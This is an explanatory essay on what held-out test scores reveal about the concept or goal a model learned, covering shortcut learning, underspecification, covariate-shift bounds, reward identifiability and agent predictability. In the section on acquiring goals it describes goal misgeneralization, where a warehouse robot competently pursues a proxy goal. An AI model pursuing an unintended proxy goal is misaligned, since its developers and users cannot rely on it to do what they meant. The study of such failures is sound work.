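# What held-out test scores can and cannot show about the concept or goal a model learned

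## What a held-out score estimates

In machine learning, a held-out set is a set of labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use afterwards to measure how often the model is right. It is usually a random part of the same pool that supplied the training examples. Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs made the first formal study of such splits in his 1961 dissertation. The practice has since become so common that Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls it the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. A high held-out score shows that a model does well on more data like the pool. It does not by itself show whether the model learned the concept its developers had in mind or something that merely went along with that concept in the pool.

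In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. Half of the 4,000 training images had a star and half had a moon. Every star was in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network reached 100% accuracy on these images and easily classified new images made the same way. When it was tested on 2,000 images in which either shape could be anywhere, its accuracy dropped to 51.0%, which is about chance.

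The network had learned to tell stars from moons by their position, not their appearance. A star placed at random lands in a "moon" quarter about half the time, so a rule based on position misclassifies about half the images. The earlier test could not show this because its stars and moons were in the same quarters as in the training images.

The intended concept is the rule the developers want the model to apply, including to inputs unlike the training pool; here it is shape. A cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the pool but is not part of that concept; here it is position. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue, scores well on the held-out set and fails on inputs where the cue and the concept indicate different labels. A conflict case is such an input, for example a star in the top left corner, where position indicates "moon" and shape indicates "star". A test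 made up only of conflict cases would have been more informative than one with random placement, because a network that relies on position would score near 0% on it, while one that guesses would score 50%.

### The procedure

Developers gather examples, each an input with its correct label. They shuffle the examples and split them, perhaps using 80% for training and holding out 20%. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its answers fit the training labels. The developers then freeze the model, run it on the held-out inputs and count the errors.

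Test examples must be held out of training because success on the training examples proves very little. A program could store every training image with its label and score 100% by looking up the answers, but have no way to label a new image. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses this kind of memorisation to explain why training accuracy alone means nothing.

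Most projects also need data for trying out design choices. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) therefore describes three sets: a training set, a development set for choosing between designs, and an evaluation set that ideally stays unused until every choice is final. If developers repeatedly use the evaluation set to choose between models, the resulting score can be too high, a problem known as adaptive overfitting.

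To interpret the final measurement, statisticians treat the pool as a sample from a probability distribution P, called the training distribution, which reflects how people collected and labelled the examples. The examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if each is drawn independently from P. The support of P is the set of inputs it can produce. In the experiment with the shapes, a star in the top left corner lies outside the support.

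The true error of a model is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw from P. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* describes this as the error on an infinite stream of further examples from the same distribution. Nobody can observe the true error directly, but the measured error, which is the fraction of the n held-out examples that the model gets wrong, estimates it. Accuracy is one minus the error in both cases.

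### How good the estimate is

An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the gap between the two. For a model fixed in advance and n independent draws from P,

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

The left side is the probability that the estimate is off by t or more. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin that holds with 95% confidence:

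t = √(ln 40 / 2n).

With 10,000 fresh test examples, t is about 0.0136, so the measured accuracy lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy. With 1,000 examples the margin is about 4.3 points, and with 100 it is almost 14. To make the margin ten times smaller, developers need a hundred times as many examples.

Estimates of how many examples bring the margin down to one point vary. Dive into Deep Learning gives roughly 15,000, using a form of the inequality that bounds the error in one direction only. Bounding it in both directions takes about 18,400, while a normal approximation gives 10,000. These differences don't matter for what follows.

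The inequality holds for any distribution and any fixed model, regardless of the model's size or how it was trained. It contains no term for the rule the model uses to reach its answers, so a model that recognises stars gets the same margin as one that recognises corners. This generality makes the held-out method useful, but it is also why the resulting number carries so little information about what the model learned.

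Suppose the researchers had tested the star-and-moon network on 10,000 fresh images from the original distribution and it had classified them all correctly. Hoeffding's bound would then put its true accuracy at 98.6% or more, which would be correct because the network really is that accurate on images with stars and moons in their usual quarters. The 51.0% does not contradict the guarantee, because those images came from another distribution. Testing on a million more images from the original distribution would not have exposed the problem either, only given a more precise estimate of the same accuracy.

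The guarantee concerns future draws from P. If the model is used on data that resemble the pool in every respect that matters to its rule, the held-out score is a good forecast, whether or not that rule is a shortcut. Such a forecast is very useful in practice. Ferrer and colleagues therefore ask that evaluation data resemble the data the system will encounter in use as closely as possible, including new speakers and unfamiliar recording conditions if the system will encounter them.

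The guarantee also requires independent draws, and a careless split can make them dependent. Ferrer and colleagues warn against dividing pieces of one long recording between the training and test sets, and against making altered copies of examples before the split. Both practices put near-duplicates of training examples in the test set, which makes the score too high. A better split prevents this, but it does not remove a correlation that runs through the whole pool.

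### Why a random split copies the pool's correlations

A random split gives every example the same chance of being held out, regardless of its label or the cues it contains. Both parts therefore have the same make-up as the pool, apart from chance variation. Suppose the background matches the label (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of a pool of 20,000 animal photographs. If the developers hold out a random half, the match rate in that half will almost always be between 94.7% and 95.3%, and a model that looks only at the background will score about 95% on it.

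In the same example, about 500 of the 10,000 held-out photographs are conflict cases, which a pure background rule gets wrong. A model that scores 99% must therefore be using something more than the background. But conflict cases count for only a twentieth of the average, so a model that relies heavily on the background can still score very well. When the cue always matches the label, as position did with the stars and moons, the held-out set has no conflict cases.

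Some correlations exist in the world, such as cows standing on grass, while others come from how the data was collected. Ferrer and colleagues describe medical speech datasets in which patients and healthy controls were recorded in different rooms or under different conditions. A model can then tell the two groups apart by the acoustics of the room. If the training, development and evaluation sets all come from such a dataset, the model will score well on the evaluation set but much worse on recordings without the pattern. One check is to train a model on only the silent parts of the recordings. If it can still predict who is ill, the recording conditions are correlated with the diagnosis.

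Labels can carry correlations too. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon that learned to favor men from earlier human decisions. Removing applicants' names did not help, since the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges. On a held-out set of the same past decisions, the tool would have scored higher for favoring men, because the labels contained the same preference. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* makes the general point that the dataset implicitly determines which problem practitioners end up solving.

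What a held-out score estimates depends on how the data were split. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that was for years a standard test for image classifiers, is an example. It was built from American government data in which Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and high school students the test digits. MNIST mixed the two sources and split them again, so both groups appear in both sets. Its test score therefore measures how well a model reads digits from the mixture, rather than how well a model trained on the employees' digits reads the students'.

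### Two kinds of overfitting

A held-out set detects one kind of overfitting, overfitting to the sample, though textbooks usually present it as the cure for overfitting in general. A model overfits to the sample when it does well on its training examples but worse on fresh draws from the same distribution. The extreme case is the program that stores its training images, and testing it on held-out images reveals the problem immediately.

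A model overfits to the distribution when it relies on regularities in the data pool that are not part of the task. The star-and-moon network did this. It had not memorised individual images, and its rule worked perfectly on new images made the same way. A held-out set from the same pool cannot reveal this kind of overfitting, because it contains the same regularities.

Geirhos and colleagues fit both failures into a scheme of four nested sets of decision rules. The largest set contains every possible rule. The second contains the rules that fit the training data, the third contains those that also pass the held-out test, and the smallest contains the intended solution. The table applies the scheme to the stars and moons. Its percentages are calculated from how the images are built, not measured. The last column assumes that stars and moons stay in their usual quarters but now cover the same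 range of areas.

| Decision rule | Smallest set it belongs to | Training images | Held-out images | Shapes placed anywhere | Sizes varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | All rules | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Look up stored images, otherwise guess | Fits the training data | 100% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Go by position | Passes the held-out test | 100% | 100% | about 50% | 100% |
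| Count white pixels (stars are larger) | Passes the held-out test | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 50% |
| Go by shape | Intended solution | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last three rows agree on every training image and every held-out image. Only an out-of-distribution test, whose inputs come from a distribution that differs in a stated way from the training distribution, can separate them, and it has to vary something on which they differ. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a design that applies the same small filters all over the image and so has trouble using position. It scored 100% both in training and with the shapes placed anywhere. That rules out position but not counting white pixels, which would have passed the same test.

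Which of the surviving rules a model learns depends on its architecture, the training data, the measure of error it minimises and the method of minimising it, which together make up its inductive bias. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, stress that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

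The innermost set is also the hardest to define. Developers who want a cow detector can rarely write down what makes something a cow, which is why they turned to machine learning. Bell and Wang reviewed how researchers decide that a correlation is "spurious" and found that very few rely on a formal causal definition. Most judge by whether the correlation is relevant to the task, holds up on unseen data, matches what a human would use, or does harm. These standards can give conflicting answers. The intended concept therefore depends on what the developers want, and a data pool records that only in part.

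### What it means for a model to acquire a goal

The same gap exists when a system learns to act instead of to classify. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward for bringing the red box to the door. In training, the red box is always on the left shelf, so "bring the red box" and "bring the box from the left shelf" call for the same movements and earn the same reward. The held-out test consists of new runs in the same kind of warehouse. Hoeffding's bound applies as before, so 10,000 independent runs put the measured success rate within about 1.4 points of the true one, but the expected result is the same for either goal.

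The goal a model acquired is the one it would pursue when the candidate goals call for different actions, including in situations that have not come up yet. This definition is about behaviour, so it does not require that the robot wants anything or that engineers could find a goal written down inside it. Suppose the red box moves to the right shelf, and the robot goes smoothly to the left one and delivers what it finds there. It has acquired a proxy goal, meaning one that earned the same reward in training as the intended goal but differs from it elsewhere. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. A robot that stalls between the shelves has lost its competence, and its behaviour there is not evidence for either goal.

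## Theory: why held-out accuracy cannot tell a concept from a cue

The star-and-moon network is one instance of a general fact with a short proof. Let f and g be decision rules that each assign a label to every possible input, and let err(f) be the true error of f on the training distribution P. Suppose f and g give the same label to every input in the support of P. Then f is wrong on a draw from P exactly when g is, so err(f) = err(g), even if they disagree outside the support. The two rules also make the same mistakes on every held-out set drawn from P, so their measured scores are identical, however large the set is.

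Most pools contain at least a few inputs on which the rules differ. Let q be the share of P on which they disagree. Where f and g agree, they make the same errors, and these cancel when one error is subtracted from the other. Where they disagree, each rule adds somewhere between 0 and q to its own error. Therefore

|err(f) − err(g)| ≤ q.

If the rules disagree on one input in a thousand, their accuracies differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and either could be the more accurate one.

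A related argument keeps the learner fixed and changes the task. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) considers a set of inputs A that occurs in use but never in training. Two labelling rules that agree outside A but give opposite labels on A produce the same training data, so a learning algorithm that sees only those data returns the same model for both. On A, that model is wrong under at least one of the rules. Suppose one company wants a cow detector and another wants a pasture detector, and both supply the same labelled photographs, in which every cow stands on grass and no picture without a cow shows grass. No algorithm trained only on these photographs can classify a cow on a beach correctly for both companies.

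Methods that search a dataset for misleading cues face the same limit. In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) look for visual features whose link to the label varies between parts of the training data. They concede that if a bed appears with every cat in the training set, there is no way to tell that "cat" is the concept and "bed" is not. Their method therefore assumes that the training data represent the wider world well enough to include some cats without beds.

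### Cows and camels

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses the now-standard example of telling cows on grass from camels on sand, and credits it to a 2018 paper by Beery and colleagues.

Suppose the background matches the animal in 98% of the pool. One candidate rule uses the animal's shape and is right 97% of the time on any background, with errors when animals are far away or half hidden. The other uses only the ground, labeling grass "cow" and sand "camel". The table counts each rule's correct answers per 10,000 photographs, first in the pool and then in a new place where half the photographs are conflict cases.

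| Photographs | Number in pool | Shape rule right | Background rule right | Number in new place | Shape rule right | Background rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background matches animal | 9,800 | 9,506 | 9,800 | 5,000 | 4,850 | 5,000 |
| Conflict cases | 200 | 194 | 0 | 5,000 | 4,850 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,700 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 9,700 | 5,000 |

In the pool, the background rule scores 98% and the shape rule 97%, so developers who choose by held-out accuracy would pick the background rule. In the new place, the background rule scores 50%, no better than chance, while the shape rule stays at 97%.

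These numbers also illustrate the inequality. In the pool, the rules disagree on 488 of 10,000 photographs, so q is 4.88%. The background rule is right on 294 of these and the shape rule on 194, which gives the difference of 100 photographs, or one percentage point. In the new place, the rules disagree on 5,000 of 10,000 photographs, and the shape rule is right on 4,850 of those.

A larger test set makes the wrong choice more likely here. On a random test set of 2,000 photographs, the shape rule would match or beat the background rule by chance about 2% of the time. On 10,000 photographs, it would almost never do so. The extra data make the developers more certain that the background rule is more accurate on photographs like those in the pool, which is true but leads them to choose the wrong rule.

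The held-out set does contain evidence of the problem. Among 2,000 random photographs, about 40 are conflict cases, and the background rule gets all of them wrong. Anyone who sorted the test photographs by background would notice immediately. But the developers first have to think of the background as a possible cue, and they need enough conflict cases to look at. If only one photograph in 1,000 is a conflict case, a random test set of 2,000 has two on average, and the probability that it has none is

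(1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135.

So about 13.5% of such test sets would contain no evidence against the background rule. The developers need about 3,000 photographs for a 95% chance of at least one conflict case. They need 100,000 to expect 100 conflict cases, which is enough for only a rough estimate of accuracy on them.

### When a held-out score carries over

A good held-out score does guarantee something about new conditions if they don't differ too much from the old ones. Let P_new be the distribution of data the model encounters in use. The guarantee assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, cows may appear on sand more often, but the correct label for those images is still "cow".

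For each input x, the density ratio is its probability under P_new divided by its probability under P. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes the usual application of this ratio, which is to give more weight to training examples that will be more common in use. The ratio also limits how much the error can grow. Let e(x) be the probability that a rule mislabels x, and let w be the largest density ratio over all inputs. Then

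err_new = Σ P_new(x) · e(x) = Σ P(x) · ratio(x) · e(x) ≤ w · Σ P(x) · e(x) = w · err.

The new error is therefore at most w times the old one. In the example, conflict cases go from 2% of photographs to 50%. If the mix within each group stays the same, each conflict case becomes 25 times as likely, and each photograph with a matching background becomes about half as likely. So w is 25, and the background rule's error can rise from 2% to at most 50%. It reaches 50% because all its errors are on conflict cases.

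For the shape rule, the same formula allows an error of up to 25 × 3% = 75%, although the actual error stays at 3%. The guarantee is weaker for the rule that holds up better because the formula uses only the total held-out error, not where the errors occur.

Tighter formulas don't fix this. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a family of bounds that Mansour and colleagues published in 2009. One member of the family replaces the largest ratio with the average ratio r under the new distribution:

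err_new ≤ √(r · err).

In the example, r is about 12.8. The shape rule's limit falls from 75% to about 62%, but this is still higher than the background rule's limit of just over 50%.

Shai Ben-David and colleagues derived a bound that uses the disagreement between rules. For a given class of rules,

err_new(f) ≤ err(f) + D + λ,

where D is the largest change, from the old distribution to the new one, in how often any two rules in the class disagree, and λ is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single rule in the class achieves. If the class contains only the shape rule and the background rule, their disagreement rises from 4.88% to 50%, so D is 45.12%. The shape rule has the smallest sum, 3% + 3%, so λ is 6%. The bound then allows an error of about 53% for the background rule and 54% for the shape rule.

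This version is more practical because D does not depend on labels. Developers can run both rules on unlabelled photographs from the new place and count the disagreements. If the rate jumped from 5% to 50%, they would know that the choice of rule now matters a great deal, but not which rule to choose. As the *Survey* points out, estimating λ usually requires at least some labelled data from the new place.

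All these guarantees weaken as conflict cases become rarer in the pool. If the background matches in 99.9% of photographs, the background rule scores 99.9%. In a place where half the photographs are conflict cases, w is 500 and the error is again 50%, despite the better held-out score. If the pool has no conflict cases, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, which is Zhao's case. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) notes that most theory assumes a bounded ratio, although unbounded ones are "quite common". Developers also rarely know the ratio. The *Survey* cites a result by Ben-David and Urner which implies that useful estimates of it can take a prohibitive amount of data.

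Under covariate shift, the correct label for a whole photograph stays the same, but the link between the background and the label can change. In the example, grass indicates a cow 98% of the time in the pool and 50% of the time in the new place. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) call this a conditional shift in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*. They distinguish it from a marginal shift, in which the backgrounds change, for example because it has snowed, but the link between background and label stays the same.

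### Cues that help and cues that tie

In the cow-and-camel example, relying on the cue raises the held-out score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure, because the most accurate rule on the training distribution is not the rule the developers want.

Even the most accurate way to combine the two rules relies on the background. When the rules disagree on a photograph from the pool, the background rule is right 294 times out of 488, or about 60% of the time, so a model given only the two answers does best by following the background every time. A model that can also detect how clearly the animal is visible could do better by using the shape when it is unmistakable, but it would still use the background in doubtful cases.

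D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnosed skin lesions partly from the ink marks doctors had drawn around the ones they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things the images don't show. If so, even a network that used everything visible in the skin would score higher on the held-out images by also using the ink, but it would lose that advantage on patients no doctor had examined yet.

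The same paper argues that many failures have a different cause, because in many perception tasks the relevant features alone determine the label almost perfectly. Suppose every animal in the pool is clearly visible, so the shape rule is always right, and the background always matches too. Both rules now score 100%, so the shape rule would not lower the held-out score, but nothing in the training procedure favors it. D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. Such models may behave very differently elsewhere.

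Their simplest illustration is a standard model of epidemics with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so the early case counts determine only that difference. Cases grow at 0.3 per day both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 1.3 and D = 1. Both versions would therefore predict held-out early days equally well. Yet by the standard formula, about 23% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and about 3% in the second. In simulations, D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of versions that fitted the early data equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The version that training returned depended on the starting value of D.

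They derived a similar result for a simplified neural network whose first layer has random weights. Two networks with different random weights have practically the same error on the training distribution. But for either network, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error while barely changing the other network's error.

If the cue improves the held-out score, models from repeated training runs should all show the same defect, and developers have to change the data or accept a lower score to fix it. If rules based on the cue and the concept get the same held-out score, the defect should vary from run to run, as D'Amour and colleagues found when they retrained several kinds of model. Developers can then require the right behaviour without losing any held-out accuracy.

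### Does simplicity favour the intended rule?

Training may still favour the intended concept over other rules that fit the data equally well. Learning algorithms have an inductive bias, often towards simple rules, and the intended concept may well be simpler than the alternatives. Few people would expect a network to learn a rule such as "go by shape, except on beaches", even though it also fits a pool without beaches. The equal-error argument alone does not rule out such a preference, because it shows only that the held-out score does not separate the rules, not which of them training will produce.

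Bayes' rule makes clear what the reply depends on. For two hypotheses about how the labels came about,

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | shape) / P(data | background).

If the two rules give the same label on every training photograph, the fraction on the right is 1, so someone who starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of shape still has those odds after a million photographs. The conclusion then depends only on the prior, the opinion held before seeing any data. One conflict case, such as a photograph of a cow on sand with the label "cow", multiplies the odds for shape by 99 if both hypotheses allow for 1% of labels being wrong. In the structural case, the data move the odds towards the background rule, because it makes 200 errors in 10,000 and the shape rule makes 300. Geirhos and colleagues likewise conclude that even very large datasets seldom constrain a model enough,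 and that "data cannot replace making assumptions".

A network's inductive bias is sometimes a good prior. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would keep it from classifying the stars and moons by position, and that is a sensible restriction for recognising shapes. But whoever chooses that design has to know beforehand that position should not matter.

A preference for simple rules can also favour the cue. A model can tell green ground from yellow ground using little more than the average colour, but it needs a far more complex rule to recognise a cow from any angle. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of this field, lists simplicity among the reasons models take shortcuts, since training tends to find a shortcut that is easier to learn than the relevant feature. Experiments with planted cues have measured this preference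 directly.

Nagarajan and colleagues asked what happens when the intended feature is simple too. In their smallest example, two numbers describe each photograph. The first stands for shape and is always +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The second stands for background and is +B or −B, and its sign matches that of the shape number in most photographs. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and answers "cow" if the total is positive. A rule this simple can classify every photograph correctly from shape alone.

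Suppose the background matches in 98% of photographs and B is 2. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts with both weights at zero and adjusts them in small steps. On the first step, each weight changes in proportion to the average product of its number and the label, which is 1 for shape and 0.96 × 2 = 1.92 for background. A cow on sand then gets a total proportional to 1 − 1.92 × 2 = −2.84, so the classifier labels it a camel. Further training corrects the mistake, because the 2% of conflict cases keep producing errors. Nagarajan and colleagues observe that the classifier that separates the two groups by the widest margin, which this kind of training eventually reaches, ignores the background completely.

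In realistic data the correction is often incomplete. In one experiment, such a classifier was trained to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with an added "background" number that correlated with the class. The digits alone were enough to separate the classes, but as the correlation in the training data got stronger, accuracy fell steadily on data where the correlation was reversed.

They trace this to two properties of the data. The statistical property is that matching photographs greatly outnumber conflict cases, so gradient descent takes a very long time to unlearn the cue. The geometric property is that a classifier can use the background for most photographs and fit the few exceptions separately, which requires smaller weights than separating all the photographs by shape. In easy tasks of this kind whose data have neither property, the classifiers they studied did not rely on the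 cue. This supports the inductive-bias reply, but only for data with no imbalance between matching and conflict cases.

If the background matches every time, the widest-margin classifier gives the background a weight B times that of shape, so a cow on sand gets a total proportional to 1 − B². The classifier calls it a camel when B = 2 and a cow when B = 0.5, even though the photographs and labels are the same and only the scale used to record the background has changed. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), which turns cows and camels into a formal test for learning algorithms, multiplies the animal features by 0.01 and the background features by 1. On that scale, a preference for small weights strongly favours the background.

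The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem for all inductive reasoning in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the second implies that emeralds first examined after t are blue.

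Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language one starts from. In ordinary English, the definition of "grue" mentions a time and the definition of "green" does not. But if "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) are the basic words, the definition of "green" has to mention t. His own solution was that people are entitled to project words that have a long record of use in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. A neural network does not share that record by default. What is simple for it depends on its architecture and on how developers encode the inputs, as the effect of B shows.

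So the prior deserves trust when something outside the pool supports it. Designers may know something about the task, such as that position is irrelevant, and build it into the model. Or a learning procedure may have a good record on similar tasks that had conflict cases. Such a record is weaker evidence than it seems, because a change as small as rescaling one feature can reverse the learner's preference.

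Developers can also rely less on the prior by collecting data under several conditions. Zhao works with a cue whose match rate differs between environments. If the background matched in 98% of photographs from one region and 80% from another, the background rule's accuracy would differ by 18 points between the regions, while the shape rule would score 97% in both. If the match rate were the same in every region, comparing regions would not help distinguish the two rules.

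## Theory: why behaviour in training leaves an agent's goal open

An agent's behaviour in training leaves its goal open, even though its long sequence of choices provides much more evidence than a classifier's single label. The oldest results on this question come from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward and an agent learns behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out the reward from observed behaviour, such as a human driver's.

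### Many rewards fit one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. A reward function assigns a number to every state the agent can be in. Let R be the list of these numbers and π the observed behaviour, or policy. P_π is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under π, and P_a is the same table for an agent that takes action a. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward that arrives one step later worth γ times as much. The total reward the agent can expect from each state is then V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, and π is optimal exactly when

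(P_π − P_a)V ≥ 0 for every action a.

A reward function fits the observed behaviour if, in every state, no other action would lead on average to a state with higher value under that reward function. This condition gives an inequality for each state and alternative action. Each inequality excludes some reward functions, but a large set usually remains. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and suggested rules of thumb for choosing among the remaining reward functions, such as taking the one under which the observed behaviour beats its alternatives by the widest margin.

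Part of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, changes no decision in any environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises such transformations more generally. A well-known one, potential shaping, can reward a robot for each step towards the door and penalise it equally for each step away, with a small correction for discounting. The rewards and penalties cancel over a round trip, so the robot gains nothing by walking back and forth.

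The rest of the ambiguity is between rewards that would lead to different behaviour in another environment. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also value a square y on the way.

The same behaviour can fit a wide range of rewards, as a simple corridor shows. Suppose square y is three steps from square x, the discount factor is 0.8, and the agent collects a square's reward at every step it spends there. If it walks from y to x and stays, the reward at y can be anything from zero to 0.8² = 64% of the reward at x. Watching more walks down the same corridor would not narrow this range. If the agent is then put in another corridor, four steps from y in one direction and eleven steps from x in the other, either choice narrows the range, because it will go to y if the reward there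 is more than 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x, and to x if it is less.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that we don't need to resolve an ambiguity about the reward if all the plausible rewards lead to the same outcome in the intended application. Someone who only wants the agent to walk down the first corridor can ignore the value of y, but the ambiguity matters once the agent moves to the second corridor.

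Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can freely redesign the environment needs few experiments to learn how much an agent values each state. The experimenter first pairs up the states and has the agent choose one from each pair. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 states. A similar procedure finds the worst state. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state, and the experimenter infers that state's value to the agent from these choices.

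They also simulated a more realistic experimenter, who could change a ten-by-ten maze only by building walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 for some square. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch offer a related remedy for agents whose choices are partly random, which is to use their behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

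All these methods assume that the agent pursues the same reward in every environment. The developers of a trained agent can't assume this. They know which reward they used in training, but the agent may have acquired a different goal that produces the same behaviour there. If they see only that behaviour, they are in the same position as someone who watches the agent in one corridor.

### When the goal is known but the agent's beliefs are not

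Even knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) begins with an observer who knows what the agent is maximising and has complete data on its decisions and their results in training. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to an internal model of causes and effects, which the observer cannot see. Utility lies between 0 and 1.

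The central assumption, called grounding, is that the agent's internal model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in the training environment. This is a strong assumption because it covers decisions the agent rarely takes, but it may be reasonable for an agent that explored widely during reinforcement learning. The environment then changes in a way the agent knows about. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When there are only two decisions, the two definitions are equivalent.

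The main example is an AI system that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1, and there are five equally common types of patient, which the system cannot tell apart. The developers now want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1. The table lists who would recover under two possible internal models, A and B.

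| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Training: treatment 0 | Training: treatment 1 | Model A, pressure held at 1: treatment 0 | Model A, pressure held at 1: treatment 1 | Model B, pressure held at 1: treatment 0 | Model B, pressure held at 1: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
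| 4 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Share who recover | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Models A and B make the same predictions for the training conditions, so no amount of training data can distinguish them. Under those conditions, a system with either model chooses treatment 1, because it helps 60% of patients instead of 40%. When blood pressure is held at 1, a system with model A still chooses treatment 1, expecting a utility of 0.8 rather than 0.2. A system with model B switches to treatment 0, expecting 0.8 rather than 0.4. Both systems have the same goal of making as many patients as possible recover.

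The two models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1 in training. They can differ about the other three types because training contained no evidence of how those patients respond at level 1.

This also limits the advantage the system could assign to treatment 1 over treatment 0. Among the 40% of patients whose response is known, treatment 1 helps both types and treatment 0 helps one, so treatment 1 has an advantage of 0.2. Either treatment could be better for all of the other 60%, so the total advantage of treatment 1 can be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Because this range includes both negative and positive values, an observer cannot rule out either choice.

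### What an observer can still rule out

Theorem 1 generalises this calculation. Suppose the change sets some variables Z to the values z, and the agent decides after observing a context c, such as the patient's age. For each decision d, let p_d be the probability in training that Z equals z, and q_d the probability that Z equals z and the context is c. Let u_d be the average utility in the cases where both hold. A grounded agent is weakly predictable in context c if and only if there are two decisions d and d* for which

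u_d · q_d / (q_d + 1 − p_d) > (u_d* · q_d* + 1 − p_d*) / (q_d* + 1 − p_d*).

The left side is the lowest expected utility of d under any internal model consistent with training, and the right side is the highest expected utility of d* under any such model. If the left side is greater, the agent will not choose d*. If no pair of decisions meets this condition, then for any d* an observer might hope to exclude and any alternative d, some model consistent with training makes the agent prefer d* to d.

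When there is no context, q_d equals p_d and the condition becomes

u_d · p_d > u_d* · p_d* + 1 − p_d*.

In the medical example, treatment 1 helps at least 40% of patients, but treatment 0 might help up to 20% + 60% = 80%, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 0. More coverage in training would change this. At level 1, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. If these rates held and more than two thirds of the training patients had been at level 1, the observer could rule out treatment 0.

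Past behaviour is informative when the new conditions were already common in training and one decision was clearly better under them. Training in several environments can also narrow the limits. If the system had learned the effects of both treatments on patients taking the second drug, model A and model B could not both have been correct about those effects.

Weaker assumptions widen the limits. If the system's predictions for training may differ slightly from the truth, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, it might consider treatment 1 worse by up to 0.55. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if an agent knows that something about a variable has changed but not how, an observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the training data.

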